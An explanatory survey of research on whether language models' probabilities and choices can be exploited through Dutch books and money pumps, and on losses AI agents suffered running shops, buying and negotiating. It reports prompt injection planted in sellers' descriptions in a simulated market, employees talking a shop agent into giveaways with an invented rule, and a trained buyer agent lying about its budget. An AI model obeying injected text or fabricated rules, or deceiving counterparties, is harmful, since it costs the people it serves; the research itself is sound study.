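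The study tested three models on 30 such scenarios. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and probability law had a violation rate above 50%. When the same questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini failed 10% of the scenarios and the open-weight model Gemma 4 failed one of the 30. The study counted violations of any size, and some scenarios had six nested events, where a single reversal was enough to fail. The rates therefore measure how often the models were incoherent, but not how much a bettor could win from them.

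### A check on newer models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models, including some from autumn 2026, follow the law of total probability, which requires a direct estimate to match the one implied by a model's other estimates. Suppose a news source with a mixed track record reports a claim. A model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is careless. The model should then give the claim a 75% chance of being true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session.

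OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between the two routes, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. Every model did well on the simpler questions when the records stated all the numbers. The gaps grew when the evidence was verbal, such as "most sources are careful", and especially when the claim had several linked parts. DeepSeek V4-Pro made persistent errors even when every number was given. Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent.

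Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings to distinguish unstable answers from incoherent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would cancel much of the gap. Many of Gemini's gaps kept the same direction, so a bettor could still exploit the averaged answers.

Within each model, larger gaps between the direct and indirect answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this is unavoidable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. The gap is still a useful warning when the truth is unknown, although it doesn't show which answer to distrust. When the two answers clearly disagreed, Gemini's indirect answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while Haiku's direct answer was usually better.

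### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that training a model to predict text can itself make its answers inconsistent. Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. Author A always writes that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and author B always writes that the Nile is longer. A writes 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the chatty ones.

Suppose that in some body of text, 80% of answers to formal questions say the Amazon is longer than the Nile, but only 20% of answers to chatty questions do. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim those same probabilities. Both are correct as predictions of what comes next, but the river's length doesn't depend on the tone of the question. If the model trades at these probabilities, a bettor can use chatty language to buy a ticket from it for 20 cents that pays $1 if the Amazon is longer, then use formal language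 to sell the ticket back for 80 cents. The bettor makes 60 cents whichever river is longer.

More text or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 80% and 20%. The training objective scores each prediction in its own context, so it doesn't penalise a model for giving different answers about the same claim in two contexts. Dragonevskiy concludes that developers would have to add a term that compares answers across contexts.

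The argument applies to a model trained purely to predict text, but developers usually train chat models further to answer questions helpfully. It also doesn't explain the stock forecasts, where the wording hardly changed and the forecasts for different events were inconsistent with each other.

Dragonevskiy looked for the effect in four small chat models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using questions in Russian and English on topics such as capital cities and the heights of mountains. Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if the typical arbitrage profit within a single format was below 5 cents per dollar for every model, and it was. But a bettor trading between the Russian and English versions could make an average of 15 cents from the smallest model and 6.4 cents from the largest. The largest model was least coherent on mountains and rivers and almost perfectly coherent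 on capitals, so its answers conflicted mainly where it was least likely to have learned the facts. Dragonevskiy noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and doesn't treat it as a test of the theory.

### Training against a bettor

Paleka and colleagues first tried correcting answers that a model had already given. Their program asked the model several related questions, worked out the bettor's best trades and returned the prices those trades would have led to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

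Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts has mixed effects on coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on questions with known outcomes, without targeting consistency. Arbitrage profits on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall and by 75% on one check about pairs of events, but rose by 46% on the negation check.

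In a single-author preprint, Dragonevskiy reports training language models directly against a betting adversary. The first experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. During training, a program calculated the largest guaranteed profit the adversary could make by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats, and added that profit to the model's penalty. The control runs trained on the same facts without this addition.

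On new negation questions, the typical guaranteed profit was 0.3 cents per dollar after this training, compared with 33 cents in the control runs. But two of the four runs collapsed. They became coherent by giving answers that no longer reflected the truth, and did no better than chance on questions that required combining two comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gives every statement a probability of 50% or gives extreme answers that are consistent with one another but unrelated to the facts. A bettor can't profit from either pattern, so the betting penalty doesn't prevent them.

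The next version added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs then met the standard for stability.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Negation bets (cents per dollar) | Bets across formats (cents per dollar) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.7 | 9.7 | 55% |
| Trained on facts only | 28.2 | 11.6 | 83% |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 11.8 | 13.7 | – |
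| Facts, accuracy penalty and bettor | 0.15 | 4.1 | 85% |

The accuracy penalty alone more than halved the profits from negation bets but did not improve consistency across formats; that improvement came from the bettor. Training on facts alone made the model more knowledgeable but slightly less coherent.

This bettor used a list of logically related statements, and nobody can write such a list in advance for ordinary conversation. Dragonevskiy therefore tried a small neural network as the bettor. It chose among eight sets of bets, four of which were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine sets, up from about half, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as it had with the earlier bettor.

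At 7 billion parameters, the negation profits fell to zero, but one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Later runs with a weaker betting penalty or a stronger accuracy penalty were all stable, though there were only two of each. The training and test questions came from similar templates, so it isn't clear how well the gains would carry over to ordinary conversation. When Dragonevskiy tested a second model family on a new phrase for "not", profits were far higher than with the familiar phrase, but still only 1/24 of those in the control runs.

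Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model had looked almost perfectly coherent within each format, partly because it was nearly certain of almost every answer. A model that answers "yes" with certainty to everything will give consistent answers to paraphrases. It will also pass a check on "A and B", because it assigns a probability of 1 to A, to B and to both together. Its incoherence shows only when it is asked about a negation. On every type of question, at least nine in ten of the 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities were above roughly 95% or below roughly 5%. Some of the questions were about invented people and places, for which a probability of about 50% is often appropriate. The smallest Qwen model was much less confident, so coherence seemed to improve with size at least partly because overconfidence increased. A model from another family was confident about real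 facts and uncertain about fictional ones, so this overconfidence isn't inevitable.

### One forecaster or many?

One could defend the models by treating separate sessions as separate forecasters, like the spouses whose joint account an exploiter can drain even though neither is irrational. If one session gives a Democrat a 50% chance and another gives the other candidates a combined 55%, neither session has contradicted itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* takes a similar view. Because the models were mostly coherent within one conversation, it attributes the conflicts between chats to the lack of a lasting shared representation rather than an inability to apply the laws of probability.

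But separate sessions don't have to disagree. A simple program could count how many of the last 60 returns fell in each range and quote those frequencies. Its answers would be coherent across any number of sessions, without any memory of earlier ones, because they would all come from the same distribution. A language model's sessions also share the same weights and, in the stock experiment, the same data, so differences of opinion can't explain the conflict as they can for the spouses. The model seems to lack a single estimate behind all its answers.

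A model should sometimes give different answers in different sessions, such as when a user asks it to play an optimist in one and a pessimist in another. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role.

Exploitability depends more on who loses money than on whether a model's sessions count as one believer or two. If a company lets a model set prices, a bettor can buy in one session and sell at a higher price in another, and the company loses the difference. The risk is lower if the company never lets outsiders trade across sessions. A company that does allow this could keep a record of earlier forecasts for the model to consult. *From Prompts to Posteriors* recommends such a record for AI systems that do scientific research.

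A record of a model's earlier answers would make its forecasts consistent without necessarily making them more accurate. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. If Gemini had seen its first answer, it could have subtracted 35% from 100% and given 65% as its second, even if 35% was a poor forecast.

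### Why a dogmatic forecaster passes

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is safe from Dutch books, because a Dutch book must profit in every outcome. If every stock did rise by 150%, all of the forecaster's prices would be exactly right, so no bet could make money.

This forecaster would still give any bettor a free ticket that pays $1 if a stock does anything else. The bettor can't lose and will almost certainly win, but the test requires a profit in every outcome, and this bet only breaks even in one. A tester could count such free tickets as exploitation too, but the forecaster could avoid that by charging a hundredth of a cent for them, because the bettor could then lose money.

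A forecaster with no opinions can pass these tests just as easily. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that, for any question with three possible answers, gives each answer a probability of 1/3 and its complement 2/3. This system satisfies every law the study checked but provides no information. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes their checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. That forecaster would fail the stock test, but one who gave each of the four ranges 25% and added up the probabilities correctly would pass.

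Adding a calibration measure would detect the dogmatist, but it can't replace the coherence test. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that widely used ways of estimating a model's confidence break the rules of coherence even when they look well calibrated.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* gives a less artificial example of probabilities that are coherent but wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the probability that a protein belonged to each of four invented classes, a problem too complex for an exact formula. It correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one, so it made up the results. It gave one class a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. Its four probabilities added up to exactly 1, so a bettor could not have made a sure profit from them. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave the same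 class 27%.

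## Whether language models' choices can be turned into money pumps

A language model that gives conflicting probabilities may also make conflicting choices. If it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its answers form the kind of cycle that a money pump exploits. But the model loses money only if someone offers it trades and it pays for them. Most of the research so far has looked for cycles in answers, not for money lost in trades.

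### Why predicting words might lead to cycles

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature affects which one is chosen. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, a temperature of zero always selects the most likely token, which is known as greedy selection. At higher temperatures the system draws a token at random, and unlikely tokens are drawn more often as the temperature rises.

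Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system that answers this way will contradict itself. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are consistent, but a greedy model will answer "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B", and those answers can't all be right. Random sampling makes things worse, because the model will then sometimes affirm A and sometimes deny it.

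The three answers are harder to defend as best guesses when they are prices. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a model gives one view a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each. The first view makes A 30% likely and B 40% likely, the second makes them 10% and 20% likely, and the third 20% and 10%. A greedy model uses the most probable figure for each price, so it prices A at 30%, B at 40%, and "A or B" at only 30%, the figure two of the views share. If it buys $100 tickets on A and on B and sells one on "A or B" at these prices, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the three views and get coherent prices of 21%, 25% and 46%.

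Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model's answers reflect these probabilities for different rankings of three options.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A greedy model therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every ranking in the table is transitive, but a majority vote among them produces a cycle, just as a company's board can have cyclic preferences when none of its members does. An exploiter could then ask the model to pay a small price for each swap.

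### Is the cycle inevitable?

Uncertainty about how to rank options makes cycles possible for a greedy model but doesn't guarantee one, so Goldstein's claim that cycles are guaranteed once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings is too strong. Suppose the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.4, while B, A, C and B, C, A have 0.3 each. A greedy model will pick B over A, B over C and A over C, which gives the consistent ranking B, A, C. If the model sampled its answers independently instead, it would produce a cycle 12% of the time.

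The argument also assumes that the probability of an answer depends only on what the question means. For example, "yes" to "Is A true?" should be as likely as "no" to "Is A not true?" A model could avoid the problem in Goldstein's example by breaking this rule. After denying A and denying B, it could give "yes" a probability of zero for "A or B". Its answers would then be consistent, but it would be worse at predicting text, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too. Goldstein therefore expects training to discourage this.

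Ignoring what sentences mean can also create new Dutch books. In an example from *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), a model divides its probability among sentences as if they were unrelated strings and assigns 0.25 to a claim and 0 to its negation.

The weakest assumption is that a model will be uncertain about its own choices. Goldstein argues that text is varied, so a good predictor of text should rarely be close to certain. This fits a model trained only on text better than a chat model, which developers train further. A model that reasons before it answers can also follow the example of Goldstein's careful person by setting out the three views in writing, averaging them, and then answering "21%" with near certainty. Separate sessions may still reach different answers, so inconsistency remains possible but is no longer guaranteed.

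Some researchers look for consistent beliefs in the internal states of models that give inconsistent answers. Goldstein replies that such states would not count as beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce sensible actions. An exploiter can ignore this dispute, because a model can accept a trade only through its outputs.

### The model or the conversation

Goldstein asks each question in a separate session. Within one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier answers, so a model that has picked A over B and B over C can use those answers to pick A over C. Goldstein accepts that such a conversation could in principle be coherent, and suggests that the agent may be the conversation rather than the underlying model. Each new conversation would then create a new agent, perhaps with different preferences.

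Goldstein compares this agent to a resolute chooser. Such a chooser keeps its money, whether or not its preferences are rational.

An exploiter could get around this protection by starting a new conversation for every trade, as a bettor can with forecasts. This workaround fails if each conversation has its own budget or if the model can read a record of past trades.

Goldstein sees a possible benefit for safety. If powerful AI systems turned against people, people might use money pumps to take away the systems' resources, even if the systems knew about the weakness. Keeping conversations short would help, because preferences may stabilize in long ones. However, a system capable of accumulating resources could probably also keep records. Criminals could also use the same weakness against a system that was serving its principal well.

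### Telling a real cycle from noise

A model that chooses at random between each pair of three options will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. One observed cycle is therefore poor evidence of cyclic preferences. Testers need to ask each question many times and compare how often the model picks each option.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, use two standards for this. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The mixture standard requires that the choices could come from drawing a transitive ranking at random for each question. With up to five options, this holds if, for any three of them,

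P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Goldstein's example meets the mixture standard, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, but it violates weak stochastic transitivity, because the model picks A over C only 40% of the time.

Order effects need a separate check. If the tester asks every question in both orders and combines the results, a model that always picks the first option listed will pick each option exactly half the time. It then looks the same as a model that chooses at random, and passes both standards. But an exploiter controls the order and can always list the new item first, so the model will choose it every time.

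The table compares five imaginary models. The last column gives the average number of offers an exploiter needs to get a model to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. These averages hold if the fee is too small to affect the model's answers and the exploiter can repeat a refused offer in a new session.

| Model | A over B | B over C | C over A | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture standard | Offers needed |
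|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes | Passes | 6 |
| Always picks the first option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes | Passes | 3 |
| Ranks A, B, C but makes many errors | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Passes | Passes | 5.8 |
| Goldstein's example, with sampling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fails | Passes | 5 |
| Always follows the cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Fails | 3 |

An exploiter who can repeat offers needs only slightly more of them to pump the coin-tosser than to pump Goldstein's model, and collects the same three fees from each. Losing money in trades therefore doesn't prove that a model has cyclic preferences, and a model that passes both tests of transitivity may still be easy to pump. The two models differ more if the exploiter can make each offer only once. Goldstein's model then completes the cycle 22% of the time and the coin-tosser 12.5% of the time, while the last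 model in the table always completes it.

Errors also come in different kinds. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, separate lapses, in which a model picks at random, from imprecision, in which it roughly follows its preferences. For a single choice between X and Y, with utilities u(X) and u(Y), their rule gives

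P(X) = (1 − ε) × 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Y)))) + ε/2

where ε is the lapse rate and β is the precision. Lapses cause the same share of errors however much better one option is, while errors from imprecision become rarer as the gap grows. For repeated games, the researchers add a tendency to repeat the last action and a tendency to plan only one step ahead.

Under this rule, a model picks the better option at least half the time, so errors of this kind can't cause a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. But the rule assumes that a single utility function lies behind the choices, so a real cycle would count as a series of mistakes.

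### Gambles, portfolios and budgets

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles that psychologists had used to look for cyclic preferences in people. One choice was between a 7/24 chance of $5 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that people may take the larger prize, but the odds at the two ends of the series differ enough to make them choose the better odds instead. The models made 60,000 choices, answering each with a single token and no memory of the others.

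The researchers checked each standard 300 times, using different combinations of model, gambles and wording. They found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 of the 600 checks, and ten of those violations were of the mixture standard. Seven of the 11 came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, and all 11 came from models tuned for chat or instructions. Six occurred with the same wording, which combined dollar signs with percentages.

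Goldstein's pattern, which violates weak stochastic transitivity but meets the mixture standard, did not appear. Its absence is only mild evidence against it, because the researchers had 20 answers for each pair of gambles, too few to distinguish a rate of 60% from 50% reliably. They also combined answers from the two presentation orders, so a model that always picked the first gamble shown would have passed.

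*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured the order effect and removed it. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, chose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They answered with one token, without reasoning first. Suppose a model's log-odds of picking the first option are 3 when portfolio X comes first and 1 when portfolio Y does. Half the difference, 1, measures the preference for X, and half the sum, 2, measures the effect of being listed first. This model prefers X to Y but will usually pick whichever comes first.

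After this correction, the models' choices were highly transitive. In sets of three portfolios where two of a model's choices implied the third, Claude 4.5 Haiku made the implied choice 85.7% of the time, and the other 11 models did so at least 95.7% of the time. Choosing at random would do so 50% of the time.

The order effects that the researchers removed were often very large. When both portfolios were identical, Gemma 4 gave the less favoured label a probability below 1 in 4,000 on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. It might not be harmless in a money pump, because an exploiter could offer the model its own portfolio back for a tiny fee and put that offer in the favoured position. Every model ranked clearly better portfolios above worse ones, but the returns differed by at least a percentage point, and the researchers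 scored the rankings after removing the order effect.

Adding an irrelevant third option also changed how likely the models were to choose one of the original two over the other, even when the third was worse than both. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, but a choice between nearly equal portfolios could flip. A seller who controls which options are offered might therefore be able to create a cycle in the models' choices by adding irrelevant ones.

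Language models' choices from budgets look consistent too. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 allocated budgets involving risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. Its average Critical Cost Efficiency Index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people score in similar experiments. But the experiment used only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets. A shopper with an efficiency index near 1 can also still have a large money pump index. A later study by Wen found that models' choices were much less consistent with revealed-preference theory when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as an economist.

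### Reasoning, moods and values

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four axioms of expected utility theory. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, regardless of family or size. The researchers conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. The models Buchanan and Foster tested did well without reasoning, perhaps because every question gave two numbers for each option, whereas some of Tak and colleagues' questions did not specify a goal.

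Tak and colleagues also prompted a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, to feel fear or anger. Without these prompts, it normally picked whichever option paid more on average. With the fear prompt it almost never gambled, and with the anger prompt it gambled even when the sure payment was worth more. Its scores on the axioms fell only modestly.

An exploiter who could write part of the prompt might profit from such swings without finding a cycle in the model's preferences. A ticket with a 10% chance of $100 is worth $10 on average. If the model's trades matched its choices, it would sell the ticket for $5 when frightened and buy it back for almost $10 when calm. It would lose nearly $5 even if its preferences were consistent within each mood.

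Models were least consistent when answering questions about values. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had argued that language models have coherent values, which become more coherent as models grow. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took some of the statements from that study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, asking each question 20 times and swapping the order of the two statements half the time. If a model picks A over B, it should also pick a more desirable version of A over B.

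The researchers tested 16 model configurations on 100 such series and counted how often a statement's win rate never fell as the statement improved. This ranged from 10.1% of the time for a version of GLM-4.5 with only basic training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But every model tested on direct comparisons between two versions of the same statement picked the better one at least 90% of the time.

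| Model | Win rate never fell, without reasoning | Win rate never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning usually made models more consistent, though not GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which became less so. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

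A failure on this test is a cycle only if the improvement lowers the statement's win rate against B from above half to below half. If the rate falls from 90% to 80%, the model still usually prefers the statement to B. Some failures may well be large enough to be cycles, because Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1. Such rates are also evidence against the model choosing at random or purely by the order of the options, since either would produce rates near one half.

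The failures were concentrated in topics such as religion and personal freedom, and Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise would have affected all topics equally. This argument is less convincing, because random errors are more common when two options are close in value, and statements on those topics may be closer in value than statements on others.

The models may also lack a preference between some of the statements. Like the traveller who can't rank Boston against Austin, a model might prefer an improved A to A but be unable to compare either with B. The test forces a choice, so the model's answers about B would be arbitrary. Charging a fee for each swap could help distinguish these gaps from real cycles, because an agent with a gap can refuse to pay, while one with a cycle prefers every swap.

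### From answers to payments

A model's answers to questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it has something to gain or lose. Abels and colleagues gave three models 15 sets of preference questions and had them play three games about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the questions did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games, but preferences and error rates estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others. Questionnaire answers, whether cyclic or consistent, are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would pay to go round a cycle.

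In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive rankings, according to Andrews. The paper's subtitle refers to rectifying these vulnerabilities "through rationality". A pump constructed from a ranking consists of trades that would lose the model money if it traded according to that ranking. To measure an actual loss, a tester has to offer the model those trades, with the fees stated, and record which ones it accepts.

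Software outside the model could stop the pump by keeping a ranking. In Goldstein's example, once the model has picked A over B and B over C, the software could record A over C without asking. But this overrules an answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.6. The ranking also depends on which questions come first. If the model first picks B over C and then C over A, the software will record B over A. An exploiter could therefore still influence which option ranks highest, but could no longer charge the model for trading in a cycle.

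Developers can also train a model to follow a chosen utility function. Buchanan and Foster did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using one nearly risk-neutral target and one more cautious target. The model's portfolio choices closely matched both. A model that followed one utility function in every choice would have no preference cycles to exploit, but this training covered only portfolio choices.

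## What AI agents lose to other parties in shops, negotiations and markets

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles can still lose money. A shopkeeper, for example, can believe a customer's lie, give discounts too readily, or settle for a poor price. Since 2025, researchers have let language models run shops, buy goods and negotiate, sometimes with real money, and have recorded what other parties gained at the models' expense. Few of the losses came from the inconsistencies that money pumps and Dutch books exploit.

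### A shopkeeper that couldn't say no

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, placed orders and answered customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the fridge. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

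Customers often got concessions from Claudius just by asking. It handed out discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold at a loss after quoting prices without checking what they cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

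Anthropic then moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It described the results in December in a second article, *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers' prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and deciding on financial requests.

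Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits this more to the tools and compulsory checks than to the chief executive, Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Some of the improvement may also have come about because employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

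Employees had moved on to other tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", after a suggestion by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this and, after a further suggestion, announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Another asked to fix a price for onions in January. The agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of one supplier's price range, with any difference from the market price settled in cash. If onions had risen to 80 cents, the shop would have owed $60. A colleague stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

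In November 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested Claudius in their newsroom for three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, it started with $1,000, could spend up to $80 per purchase, and gave away its entire inventory. In the reporters' account, quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), the newspaper's director of data journalism told Claudius that it was breaking an invented company rule and must stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports a final balance more than $1,000 below zero. The reporter's account, republished by To Vima, describes the business as bankrupt.

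### Buying from dishonest sellers

Claudius was a seller facing dishonest buyers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied the opposite case in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer had an agent that searched for a restaurant or building contractor, talked to the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The customer's gain from a purchase was

value × fit − price

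where fit is 1 if the purchase included everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $12 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The right meal at that price is worth $24 − $12 = $12 to the customer. The same meal at a restaurant without music leaves the customer $12 worse off than buying nothing.

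The dishonest businesses wrote their tricks into their own descriptions. Some cited fake awards or reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. In a basic version, the business ordered the agent to choose its restaurant. In a stronger one, it announced an emergency and claimed that its competitors were under investigation.

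Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strong injection raised Gemini agents' average payments to a dishonest restaurant to 1.6 out of a possible 3. Prompt injection often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews. The manipulator's income from these payments isn't the same as the customer's loss, because a restaurant with fake awards might still serve the right meal at a fair price.

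A seller could also win an order without lying, by answering first. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The customer loses nothing if the proposals are equally good, but a fast seller could charge more than its slower competitors and still get the order. Bansal and colleagues also found that lengthening the list of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. One possible reason is that an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad proposal first.

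### Bargaining badly

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured losses in a market where nobody was trying to cheat. Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy. Their agents then traded for a week without human intervention, each with a budget of $100. In the version of the market whose deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

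Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, making four in all. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices.

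AI agents can bargain badly even when they know what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some negotiating agents what their partners valued. The agents used this information accurately in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often conceded what the partner wanted without asking for enough in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

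An opponent can learn to use opening offers against AI agents. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent trained to pay as little as possible. In a sample negotiation, the seller's cost was $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56, so a deal could create $32.76 of value. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer falsely said it could pay no more than $30. They settled at $30, which gave the buyer 79% of the value.

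*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people easily exploited language models through persistence and adversarial prompts, and models conceded when a human would have held out.

Some bargaining losses benefit nobody, so a test that counts only the adversary's winnings would miss them. In simulated supply-chain negotiations where each round of delay reduced a deal's value, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents reached agreement 99.4% of the time when the seller made the first offer. But they took three rounds on average, twice as many as the theoretical benchmark, and kept 65.8% of the available value, compared with 92.9% for the benchmark.

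### Auctions with cheap models

Cattle Trade is a card game in which four players collect sets of animals by bidding in auctions and making hidden offers to one another. A player's score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of those sets. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs. One of the programs tracks the other players' cards and money and tries to bid just above what an opponent can afford.

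In games between one model and three programs, a model as strong as the programs would have won 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%. GPT-5.4 Nano won 14.3%, DeepSeek v3.2 won 10.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 won 7.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none. The weakest model's average bid was about two and a half times the value of the complete set the card belonged to. In a typical game it scored 0.23 points per coin spent, compared with 1.77 for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the models occasionally bid more than they had, which the programs never did.

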